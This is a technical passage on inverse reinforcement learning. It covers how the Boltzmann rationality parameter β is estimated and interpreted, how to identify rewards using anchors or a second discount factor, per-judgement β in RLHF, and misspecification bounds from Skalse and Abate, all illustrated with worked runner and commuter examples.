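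The method is fast, but it treats a rough estimate of the policy as if it were exact. Sanghvi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between correctness and computation. Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced the problem in 2002 by using the fitted reward to compute a better policy and repeating the fit, usually for fewer than ten rounds. Their method benefits because the soft policy maximises the soft value. Near a maximum, small errors in the policy hardly affect the value, so they have little effect on the estimated weights in large samples. The self-consistent policy doesn't maximise its own value, so an observer using that model has less protection against errors in step 1.

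#### Classification and regression

van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, removed the need for a list of features. Their method, also for the soft planner, starts from the fact that log π is already a reward that fits. It then looks for the shaping that satisfies a chosen convention, such as "stopping is worth 0" or "the rewards in each state average 0":

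1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Use a regression to predict, from the current state and action, the future value that the convention implies. Repeat this a few times, each time using the previous prediction.
3. Subtract the discounted prediction and adjust each state's rewards to meet the convention.

Each round of regression multiplies the remaining error by γ, so the number of rounds needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of records. The general rule suggests adapting the method to the self-consistent planner by adding a regression that predicts the entropy of the choice in the next state. The observer would add γ/β times this prediction to the reward before adjusting the reward to satisfy the convention.

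van der Laan and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on three small grids. In the hardest case, where the older method couldn't represent the true reward, their results table gives an average error of 0.23 for the new method and 0.83 for the old one. The figures in the paper's prose are different and even give the new method a lower correlation with the truth, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

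The evaluation also doesn't test how the method divides value between present and future rewards, which is where the three planners differ. It measures error in the gaps between the Q-values of different actions in the same state, and under the Boltzmann rule these gaps are the log odds of the policy. A good score therefore shows only that the classifier learned the policy well.

#### Data on every action

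An observer who starts from the policy needs data on every action, including the bad ones. If the runner never stops during the observation, the estimated probability of stopping is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. Rare actions are nearly as troublesome, because seeing an action twice in 100 visits instead of once changes its inferred value, relative to the common actions, by about (log 2)/β, or 0.69 at β = 1. Reliable people are hard to study in this way because they seldom make the mistakes that would show how bad their other options are.

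For their error bounds, van der Laan and colleagues assume that every state and action relevant under their convention appears often enough in the data. A classifier can fill gaps by generalising from similar states, but the inferred reward then depends on which states it treats as similar. An observer who assumes a reward with only a few weights can work with less data, but risks assuming the wrong features.

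The data must also come from a single policy. Suppose two self-consistent runners both have r = 0.2, but one continues 63% of the time and the other 93.4%. If an observer combines equal numbers of their sessions, the overall rate is 89%, which implies r = 0.25 instead of the 0.2 they share. Two-step methods avoid having to select a policy for one person with a long record, but not for many people with short records.

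### A second discount factor or environment

The runner's figures all depend on knowing that stopping is worth 0. Economists call an action like this, whose reward the observer knows in advance, an anchor. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though they fit the behaviour perfectly, and predictions for a changed environment may fail.

For example, suppose the self-consistent runner values a hot shower after stopping at 1. Her running 63% of the time now implies that a lap is worth 0.210 instead of 0.200, and running forever is still the best policy. But if the track is about to close and another lap would mean missing the shower, she compares 0.210 with 1 and runs the lap 31% of the time. An observer who assumed that stopping was worth 0 would predict 55%, because the shaping is harmless only when a lap leads back to the same decision.

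Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations can replace the anchor. Suppose the observer knows the policies of two soft planners with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value for each state. Setting the two formulas equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If the discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough, which Cao and colleagues call a value-distinguishing pair, these equations determine the reward up to a constant.

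In the runner's case, suppose that a soft planner with the same tastes but γ = 0.5 continues 46.5% of the time. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of being at the decision for the patient and the impatient runner. The two expressions for the reward of stopping must agree, and so must those for a lap:

V₁ + log 0.37 = V₂ + log 0.535

0.01V₁ + log 0.63 = 0.5V₂ + log 0.465

The solution has V₁ close to 0.99, which gives about 0 for stopping and −0.452 for a lap. The observer has recovered the value of stopping instead of assuming it. No constant is left undetermined in this case, because nothing happens after the session ends.

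Cao and colleagues also tried this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Given only the exact policy for γ = 0.95, their software found a wrong reward that reproduced the policy from each of six starting points. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the software recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error.

Inferring the reward from real data would be harder, because the policies have to be estimated and similar situations magnify the estimation errors. Solving the runner's two equations involves dividing by the difference between the discount factors. With 0.95 and 0.25, this multiplies errors by about 1.4, but with 0.99 and 0.98 it multiplies them by 100. Two discount factors are always enough in one standard class of control problems, with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, but not in every decision process.

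The theorem extends to the other two planners under the same condition. Their extra terms depend only on the policies, which the observer knows, so the equations have the same unknowns with the same coefficients. Each planner will generally give a different answer, but an observer may be able to rule some of them out. With five actions and ten states, there are 50 equations and only 20 unknowns, so a wrong planner will usually leave them without a solution. The runner's problem has too few actions for this check, but a known anchor can take its place. If stopping really is worth 0 and β stays at 1, the three inferred rewards predict different behaviour as soon as something changes:

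| Change | Optimal-value | Self-consistent | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| γ falls to 0.5 | 50% | 57% | 47% |
| The track closes after the next lap | 50% | 55% | 39% |

An observer can't easily change how patient somebody is, and two people with different discount factors may have different tastes. Closing the track is more practical. A known deadline can provide similar information without an experiment, because people's choices change as it approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that these changes are enough to identify a soft planner's reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows what the person gets at the end, and the person's actions lead to a sufficiently varied set of states.

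## What β measures and whether it can be known

The rewards inferred for the runner all depend on the assumption that β is 1. Each of the three formulas used to infer them contains the factor 1/β, so an observer who assumes a β of 0.5 will infer rewards twice as large from the same laps. The observer can't determine which β is right from her laps alone.

### Larger rewards or more reliable choices

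Suppose we double every reward and halve β. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product βQ, and this stays the same under each planner:

- **Optimal-value planner.** Doubling the rewards doubles every Q\*, which cancels the halving of β.
- **Self-consistent planner.** For any fixed policy, doubling the rewards doubles every Q^π. A policy that was self-consistent before is therefore still self-consistent. If there were several, they all remain.
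- **Soft planner.** The entropy bonus has a weight of 1/β, so halving β doubles the bonus along with the rewards. The soft values double as a result.

A self-consistent runner with a reward of 0.4 per lap and β = 0.5 can therefore follow the same 63% policy as one with a reward of 0.2 and β = 1. Pitis concludes that claims about the right β are meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. He points out that tuning both the scale of a learned reward and β when training a language model is redundant, because only their product matters.

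β has units. If rewards are in pounds, β is measured per pound, and switching to pence divides it by 100.

### Fixing the scale

If the observer knows the reward, they can calculate β from the choices. Suppose someone pays the commuter £1 for each morning she goes to platform 1, and nothing else about the platforms matters to her. If she goes there nine times out of ten, β is log 9, or about 2.2 per pound.

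Researchers can estimate β with a calibration task, in which they tell a person which reward to pursue. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues find the β that makes the person's choices most probable under that reward, then use it to infer unknown rewards. In simulations, four known rewards with five responses each were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05.

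The observer can also fix the scale by convention. Ghosal and colleagues consider only rewards whose squared weights sum to 1. A Bayesian prior constrains the scale less strictly, by making very large and very small rewards implausible. The resulting β describes choices relative to the assumed size of the rewards and does not measure how strongly the person feels.

If several people share a reward, their choices reveal the ratios between their β values but not the values themselves. For example, if one commuter chooses the better platform 73% of the time and another 99.3%, their log odds are about 1 and 5, so the second has five times the β of the first. This assumes that both care equally strongly about the platforms, not just that they agree on which is better.

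Without that assumption, we can't use β to compare people. Suppose Anna and Ben both choose platform 1 88% of the time. Anna might value it at 2 more than platform 2 and have a β of 1, while Ben values it at 1 more and has a β of 2, or the reverse. If there is room for only one of them on the early train, we can't tell from their choices who would lose more by missing it.

Calibration doesn't fully solve this problem. It measures how reliably Anna collects points in the task, but the observer has to assume that a point matters to her as much as a unit of reward does outside the task. Ghosal and colleagues also assume that an experimenter can get someone to adopt a chosen reward, which they acknowledge may be difficult in some settings.

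An observer can answer some questions without knowing β. If the commuter pays up to £2 more for a seat, the ratio between her rewards for a seat and for money is the same at every β, so the observer can value a seat in pounds.

### Four sources of apparent noise

β is often called a measure of rationality, but at least four different things can make it low:

| Source | What would raise the estimated β |
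|---|---|
| Carelessness | The person pays more attention |
| Difficulty | The station gets clearer signs |
| Tastes missing from the model | The observer records more of what the person sees |
| Systematic bias | The observer uses a planner that includes the bias |

In the last two cases, the estimate of β can change even if the person doesn't. If the commuter avoids platform 2 when she has a heavy bag, an observer who starts recording her bags will estimate a higher β. The right help also depends on the cause. An assistant helps her by correcting careless slips, but not by correcting choices she made for reasons it can't observe.

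An estimate of β also carries over to a new situation only if its causes do. Suppose the commuter is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, while the observer assumes 0.9. If everything at stake arrives one step later, she multiplies the difference in value between her options by 0.5 where the observer expects 0.9, so she behaves exactly like someone with a discount factor of 0.9 and 56% of her β. If everything arrives two steps later, she behaves like someone with 31% of her β. A single β can therefore reproduce the effect of her impatience perfectly when all the delays are the same, but only roughly when they differ.

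Ghosal and colleagues tested this substitution on simulated people with three biases: short-sightedness, attention to only the most intense moments, and optimism or pessimism about how actions would turn out. They measured regret, which is 0 if planning for the inferred reward does as well as planning for the true one, and 1 if it does no better than acting at random. For people with both of the first two biases, assuming β = 1 gave a regret of 0.37. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases exactly.

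For optimism, fitting β didn't help because the best β varied considerably from one reward to another, so a value from the calibration task was a poor guide to the next. For extreme short-sightedness, the best β was stable and the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely, but the observer still recovered the reward less well than one who knew the bias. The predicted behaviour was nearly the same for many different rewards, so even a stable β doesn't guarantee the right reward.

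### When some choices are harder than others

Difficulty often varies from place to place, and a constant β then turns differences in difficulty into differences in preference. Suppose the commuter changes trains at a small station with clear signs and at a large, confusing one. The right train matters twice as much at the large station, but an observer who assumes β = 1 everywhere reaches the opposite conclusion:

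| Station | True value of the right train | True β | Takes the right train | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| Large | 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |

More data won't help, and neither will a different constant for β, since that would only multiply both inferred values by the same number. If a delay means she can catch only one of the two trains, an assistant relying on these values will give up the one that matters more to her.

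If the observer estimated a separate β for each station, the trade-off between β and reward would apply at each station separately. At a station with two trains, the observer would learn which one the traveler prefers but not how strongly. To compare the stations, the observer needs outside evidence of difficulty, such as how often the traveler finds the right train at each one when paid a known amount to do so.

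### What a wrong β does

To study the effect of a wrong β, Ghosal and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid whose squares had four colours, each with its own reward. The observer received five responses from a simulated person and had to infer the four rewards. Each response was of one of three types:

- **A demonstration.** The person steers through the grid.
- **A comparison.** The person says which of two routes is better.
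- **An emergency stop.** The person chooses the point at which a robot should stop.

When the person's choices were much noisier than β = 1 implies, an observer who assumed β = 1 had far higher regret than one who fitted β. Fitting β worked about as well as knowing its true value. When the person was more reliable than the observer assumed, regret was hardly any higher, although the inferred reward values were less accurate.

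The asymmetry arises because an observer who assumes a high β takes every slip as strong evidence about the person's reward. If a choice is worth d less than the best option under the person's true reward, an observer who assumes β̂ gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β̂d) under that reward. When d = 2, the limit is 14% at β̂ = 1 and 0.005% at β̂ = 5, so an observer who assumes the higher value has to look for some other reward that makes the slip sensible.

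An example shows where this search can lead. Let the commuter value an early arrival at 0.8 and a seat at 0.6, with a true β of 1. When two trains differ only in arrival time, she takes the earlier one 69% of the time, and when they differ only in seats, she takes the one with a seat 65% of the time. The observer sees a great many choices, with equal numbers of each kind, and knows that the squares of the two weights add up to 1. The weights that fit best are:

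| Assumed β | Early arrival | Seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

At an assumed β of 5, the true weights would have her choosing the earlier train 98% of the time and the seat 95% of the time. She makes mistakes much more often than that. Shrinking both weights would fit her choices better, but the observer can shrink only one, which leaves a bad fit on the other. It then infers that a seat on each of two trains is worth 0.33 in total, less than one early arrival, although she values the two seats at 1.2.

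An assumed β of 0.2 is also wrong by a factor of five, but it barely affects the weights. With β this low, all the permitted rewards predict choices too close to 50%, and the best-fitting one has weights in nearly the right proportions.

If the observer could choose any size for the weights, an assumed β of 5 would give 0.16 and 0.12, which are also in the right proportions. So the problem comes from combining a high β with a fixed reward scale. An observer with no fixed scale can plan well for this commuter even with the wrong β, but will make errors when comparing her reward with something measured independently, such as another passenger's reward.

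Ghosal and colleagues also give a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, no reward fits better than the true one, whatever β the observer assumes. The proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, and the claim isn't true in general. If the commuter always took the earlier train and the seat, then for an observer who assumed β = 1, weights of 0.71 and 0.71 would fit better than the true weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Their advice to guess low is still reasonable when slips are common, but it is supported by the simulations and the harm slips cause, not by this proof.

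Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with the optimal-value planner. In small gridworlds, they tested four true values of β, ranging from nearly random to optimal behaviour, and had the learner assume each of the same four values. They ran each combination with 30 random seeds and gave the learner 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the person was less reliable than they were. With more demonstrations, the true β mattered more, but a slight underestimate was still safer than an overestimate.

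They measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, compared with how much the demonstrator gave it, so the measure tests predictions and not the inferred reward. Still, one reason to assume a low β when data are scarce is that it keeps a single odd choice from outweighing the prior.

#### Choosing what to ask

Underestimating β can impair inference when the observer also chooses which questions to ask. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) but almost random at demonstrations (β = 0.1). An observer who assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, chose worse questions and inferred worse rewards. Using the right β was particularly important for choosing questions in this case.

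Even if a person has the same β for every type of response, the most informative type depends on the value of β. Demonstrations carried more information than comparisons when people were reliable, and less when they were unreliable. A person giving a demonstration can choose among many routes, and a noisy person will mostly choose ones that reveal little. A comparison limits the choice to two routes, and the observer can pick a pair that separates the rewards it is considering.

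Ghosal and colleagues then tried the method on seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Demonstrations were deliberately hard because the grid ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding if the person pressed nothing. For each reward, the observer estimated β from the other four rewards.

Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the observer could choose between the two types of question (p = 0.0001). The study was small, and its 35 trials aren't independent because they came from only seven people. It also didn't test inference of people's own preferences, because the experimenters assigned every reward, including those the observer had to infer.

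### A different β for each judgement

Companies train language models partly on human comparisons. People say which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict these judgements, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The usual formula for the judgements is a Boltzmann choice between the two responses with a constant β.

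Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a separate β for each comparison. Earlier proposals had varied β by annotator or by the difficulty of the question. Here a second language model estimates the probability D that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias, and β follows from

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A comparison with a β near 0 has almost no effect on the reward model, because the formula then predicts a 50% chance of either answer whatever the rewards are.

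One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter and colleagues built training data from thousands of questions designed to provoke such errors, and labelled the biased answer as the preferred one in a set proportion of cases. They then measured how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer:

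| Biased labels for each correct one | Constant β = 1 | β varied by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model scored 42.4%. With three biased labels for each correct one, setting β to a constant 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as setting it to 1. We should expect this, since a constant β mainly changes the scale of the learned reward.

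The improvement depends on the judge's accuracy. The model's score rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where its accuracy was close to chance. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, by reversing its verdicts where they were consistently wrong.

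In this method β is better thought of as a weight for how far the judge trusts each label. It no longer describes how a person chooses, because the probabilities it gives for the possible choices don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose the correct answer has a reward 2 higher than the biased one, and that β is 1 if the person picks the correct answer and 0.1 if they pick the biased one. The formula then gives the correct answer a probability of 88% and the biased answer 45%, which add up to 133%.

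Horter and colleagues have a good reason for making β depend on the answer, because lowering it for every difficult question would also discard the judgements of people who avoided the trap. But the method then relies on the judge to recognise good answers. That is fairly safe for the Linda puzzle, which has a correct answer, but much less safe for matters of taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Their labels were also simulated, so we don't yet know how well the judge would pick out biased answers from real annotators.

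### A different β for each feature

Someone may also be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The variation could mean that the person doesn't mind where the cup goes, or that they were too busy to control it.

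Their model gives each feature i its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(path) )

Here φ_i measures the feature, such as closeness to the laptop, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how much attention they gave it. An observer can infer only the product β_iθ_i from the choices. This model therefore has an unknown scale for each feature, rather than one for the whole reward as with a single β, so a product near zero could mean that the person cared little about the feature or gave it little attention.

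Merker and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by having the robot ask for clarification. Features that a person controls tend to vary little between demonstrations, so the robot looks for features that vary a lot. It judges each feature's variation by comparing it with simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore that feature. To limit its questions, the robot uses a language model's estimate of which features are likely to matter. It then tells the person, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations.

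If the person now keeps the cup well away from the laptop, the earlier variation came from inattention. If the distance still varies, they probably don't mind how close it gets. Merker and colleagues report that asking such questions recovered rewards significantly better than asking random questions or collecting more demonstrations, both in simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm.

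The question assumes that people who are paying attention to the laptop act on what they already wanted. But someone might take the question as a hint that the distance should matter, and stay away from the laptop to please the robot.

### Does a higher β mean better results?

It seems natural that a more reliable person should earn more reward. Pitis's proof that this holds for the soft planner takes only a few lines. Take two values β₁ > β₂, and let J₁ and J₂ be the expected rewards of the two soft policies and H₁ and H₂ their expected discounted entropies. Each policy is the best one for its own β, so

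J₁ + H₁/β₁ ≥ J₂ + H₂/β₁

J₂ + H₂/β₂ ≥ J₁ + H₁/β₂

Adding these and rearranging gives (H₂ − H₁)(1/β₂ − 1/β₁) ≥ 0. The second factor is positive, so H₂ is at least as large as H₁. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ (H₂ − H₁)/β₁ ≥ 0.

The proof doesn't work for the other two planners, because neither maximises a sum of this kind. Give the commuter's difficult route ten changes instead of five, with 9 for a faultless trip, nothing after a mistake, and 6 for the direct train. Without discounting, her average rewards are:

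| β | Optimal-value | Self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.81 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 3.88 |
| 0.2 | 3.38 | 4.61 |

As β rises from 0 to 0.1, the optimal-value commuter does worse than if she chose at random, because she chooses the difficult route more often well before she can follow it reliably.

The self-consistent commuter avoids this trap, but a self-consistent planner can fall into a different one. Suppose a walker can use an open gate, for a reward of 8, or a locked gate with a keypad. The right code leads to a reward of 7, and each of 999 wrong codes leads to a reward of −3. At β = 0.6, the walker would enter a wrong code 71% of the time, so the locked gate looks much worse than the open one and the walker chooses it on only 0.8% of walks. At β = 1, the walker would enter a wrong code only 4% of the time, so the locked gate looks almost as good as the open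 one and the walker chooses it on 19% of walks. The average reward falls from 7.94 to 7.72 because getting better at the keypad makes the walker more likely to choose the worse gate.

If the choices never end, the self-consistent policy can also jump as β changes. With a reward of 0.2 per lap and γ = 0.99, the runner's policy jumps at β = 1.44, which raises the value of being at the decision from 0.7 to nearly 20.

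This makes β a poor way to rank runners even when the observer knows the reward exactly. At this reward, the best policy is never to stop. A runner who continues 99.9% of the time comes much closer to it than one who continues 75% of the time, and earns about 18 on average, compared with 0.6. But under the self-consistent model her β is 0.38 and the other runner's is 1.41, which would make her the less rational of the two.

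## How much a wrong planner costs

Every planner that researchers use is wrong to some degree, so an observer needs to know how much an error in the planner affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate write that the problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate planner gives a mostly accurate reward, but may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the planner can cause a large error in the reward.

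Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal-value planner finds the right course of action for anyone whose most common choice is always the best one. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a very different reward. Both results can hold because the papers use different standards for the inferred reward, and because the bad cases often require rewards that an observer might have good reason to exclude.

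### What it means to tolerate an error

Suppose the observer assumes a planner f, but the person follows a different planner g. With unlimited data, the observer learns the person's whole policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and looks for a reward R̂ that explains it:

f(R̂) = g(R)

Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if, for every R, every such R̂ is equivalent to R. They also require that f can produce every policy that g can, so that the observer can always find an explanation, and that the method works when the person actually follows f.

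The learned reward R̂ can be equivalent to the true reward R by two standards. The lenient standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, which is enough for an assistant that can follow an optimal policy. The strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the assistant may have to choose among suboptimal policies.

### Noise is tolerable but habit is not

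Skalse and Abate prove that if the person has some chance of taking every action, the optimal-value planner meets the lenient standard if and only if the person's most common actions in each state are exactly the best ones. Actions that tie for best must therefore also tie for most common.

In each state, the optimal-value planner most often takes the action with the highest Q\*. Whatever reward the observer infers, its optimal actions are therefore the ones that the person takes most often. The inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies if and only if those actions are also optimal under the true reward.

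This covers many people who don't follow the Boltzmann rule. Suppose three trains are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the commuter, and she takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all three. Overall, she takes the best train about 93% of the time and each of the others about 3%. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the best train is worth 3.3 more than either of the others. The true differences are 1 and 10, but an assistant using the inferred values will still put her on the best train.

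The strict standard catches the error. The observer thinks that the trains worth 9 and 0 are equally good, so if the best train doesn't run, the assistant may put her on the worst one. The standard also catches the error with the commuter who was careful at a small station and careless at a large one. The observer knew the right train at each station, but not which choice mattered more to her.

Persistent errors do not meet even the lenient standard. If a driver takes a longer road on every trip because it is the one she knows, her assistant will take the longer road too. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds for randomness of almost any form, but not when a habit or bias makes a worse action the usual one.

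The other common planners tolerate less:

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Optimal-value | Any, if the most common action is always the best | A wrong β |
| Soft | A wrong β, and others that are hard to describe | A wrong β |

An observer who assumes perfect rationality infers that every action the person uses is optimal. This is correct only if the person uses exactly the optimal actions. Even then, the observer can't recover the full ranking of policies, because many rankings share the same top policy.

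An observer who assumes the optimal-value planner can misread a soft planner, because a soft planner's most common action need not be the best one. For example, the soft runner usually continued although she disliked laps, and such an observer would have made her run forever.

A wrong β is harmless under either standard because it only rescales the inferred reward. It is also the only error that meets the strict standard, since the other changes that preserve the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, don't affect the person's choices. This holds only if the observer can choose the scale of the reward. The observer who misjudged the commuter's tastes had fixed the scale.

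### Applying the theorem to a self-consistent person

Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to any person who gives every action some probability, as a self-consistent person does. They define the Boltzmann planner with Q\*, so they don't state the theorem for the self-consistent planner, and the application below is not one of their results.

On the ledge, at β = 0.1, the self-consistent walker takes the risky path 49% of the time. It therefore chooses the safe path more often, although a walker who never slipped would get 10 from the risky path and only 8 from the safe one. The guarantee doesn't cover this walker. An observer who assumes the optimal-value planner, and who already knows the rewards for the safe path and at the ledge, has to infer that the walker dislikes the risky path by about 2.4. An assistant that never slipped but believed this would take the safe path and get 8 instead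 of 10.

If the walker itself has to follow the advice, the safe path is the right choice, because a walker that slips 12% of the time gets only 7.6 from the other path. Judging by "optimal policies" assumes that whoever acts on the reward can carry out the plan.

At β = 0.2, the walker takes the risky path 58% of the time, and the observer does not make that mistake. But the theorem requires the most common action to be the best one for every possible reward. If all the rewards are halved at the same β, the walker again takes the risky path 49% of the time. So no finite β above zero is high enough for a general guarantee on this layout.

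For a particular reward, it is easy to give a condition under which the error can't occur. With two options at the ledge, noise lowers its value by at most 0.28/β. If the best action at the fork leads by more than that in Q\*, it stays the most common one. The risky path leads by 2, and the limit is 2.8 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 0.2. With n actions in every state and no last choice, the bound that Pan and colleagues proved gives a limit of

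γ log(n) / (β(1 − γ))

which is 69 for two actions, γ = 0.99 and β = 1. The self-consistent planner is therefore a safe stand-in for the optimal-value one only when the person is reliable, when the choices differ greatly in value, or when few choices remain.

The theorem assumes that each reward gives one policy, so it is harder to apply when a reward has several self-consistent policies. Skalse and Abate suggest requiring the observer to succeed whichever of the allowed policies the person follows. The runner's case meets this requirement because, under every one of her self-consistent policies, she continues more than half the time exactly when laps have a positive reward, which is also when running forever is optimal.

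An observer can also go wrong by assuming the self-consistent planner when the commuter really values actions by Q\*. When she took the direct train on 55% of mornings, an observer who assumed the self-consistent planner sent her by the junction, while one who assumed the optimal-value planner left her on the direct train. By the strict standard, an observer who assumes the self-consistent planner can tolerate only a wrong β, because a policy that is self-consistent for one reward and β determines the reward up to shaping and scale.

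### A wrong discount factor

A wrong discount factor γ does more harm than a wrong β because it interferes with potential shaping. Shaping moves reward between the present and the future, and the amounts cancel for only one value of γ.

Take the commuter's railway again, with rewards of 6 for the direct train, 0 for the ride to the junction, 10 for platform 1 and 0 for platform 2. Her discount factor is 0.9, but an observer assumes 0.95. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the observer know that the direct train is worth 6 and that β is 1. Her policy shows that the junction route is worth 3 more than the direct train and that platform 1 is worth 10 more than platform 2. The observer can add any amount to both platforms and take it back from the ride:

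| Added to both platforms | Inferred reward for the ride | Value of junction route at γ = 0.95 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 60 | −57.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 100 | −95.5 | 9 | 3.5 |

All three rewards explain her behaviour perfectly under the observer's assumptions. But at her real discount factor, the last two wrongly make the direct train look better than the junction route.

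An assistant that keeps using a discount factor of 0.95 on the same railway won't make this mistake, because all three rewards still favour the junction route at that value. The errors in inference and planning cancel until somebody corrects the discount factor or changes the railway. Skalse and Abate judge both rewards under a single discount factor, so their standard exposes the error.

The example also shows why the theorem applies to an error in γ of any size. If the observer assumed 0.901 instead of 0.95, the junction route would still look worse than the direct train after 3,000 was added to both platforms. The closer the observer's guess, the more extreme the reward must be to cause a problem, but the guarantee has to hold for every reward, including extreme ones. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary considerably, so an observer can't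 expect to get γ exactly right.

An observer can exclude these cases with outside knowledge. If platform 2 leads nowhere and the observer knows it is worth 0, nothing can be added to its value, and the only remaining error is 0.5 on the ride. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a wrong discount factor γ does no harm if exactly one step in the environment has a reward, because γ then doesn't affect which policy is best. A prior that favours small rewards usually helps too, but only if the person's true reward is also small.

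### A wrong idea of what actions do

A mistake about the transition probabilities has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with someone walking on a slippery grid. When she tries to step right, she lands on the square directly to her right, the one above it or the one below it, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

Two rewards, with numbers chosen to fit the slippery-grid example, show the problem. The first gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares to the right. The second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal. Both give the same amounts with the opposite sign for the matching squares to the left, and 0 for landing directly above or below. Trying to step right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, so both predict the same behaviour on the slippery grid.

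Suppose the observer thinks that every step goes exactly where the walker aims. Then one reward favours going right, and the other favours going left. If the walker usually steps right, the observer will infer a reward that favours landing directly to the right, even though the true reward might be the one that penalises landing there.

This problem arises only when three neighbouring squares have very different rewards. It disappears if the reward depends only on how far right the walker gets. But in some environments the reward does change sharply between neighbouring squares, for example where there is a hole beside the path.

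### How far apart two rewards are

So far, two rewards either agree about the best policy or don't. This can't distinguish a small mistake from a disaster. Comparing rewards as lists of numbers doesn't help either, because doubling every reward makes a large difference to the list and none to the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance called STARC:

1. For each reward, take every reward that differs from it only by potential shaping or by changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same.
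2. Pick the smallest of these, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squares.
3. Rescale it so that the squares sum to 1, unless it is zero everywhere.
4. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results and halve it.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits the loss from following one reward when the other is true. This loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes.

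Using this distance, Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can cause large errors even away from near-ties. For any two different discount factors, there are two rewards that explain the same behaviour, one under each factor, and are at least about 0.5 apart, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next. The result holds for every planner whose output is unchanged by potential shaping, including the self-consistent planner once some rule picks a single policy for each reward.

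Inverse reinforcement learning provably cannot tolerate even small errors in the observed policy if it assumes a planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward. For example, a Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 who values platform 1 at 0.01 more than platform 2 goes there 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes there 49.75% of the time. The policies are nearly identical, but the rewards are a distance of 1 apart.

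The result seems less serious in these terms, because sending the commuter to the wrong platform reduces her reward by only 0.01. The STARC distance rescales each reward before comparison, so a reversed preference counts as a complete failure however weak it was. That standard is right if the same preference will later decide something important, but it overstates the loss at the station.

Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't solve the problem, although they accept that rewards close to zero are unlikely. A reward of 100 at both platforms and −90 for the ride has large values, but it is only shaping, so all behaviour is equally good under it. Adding 0.01 at one platform or the other gives two large rewards with opposite rankings that lead to almost the same behaviour.

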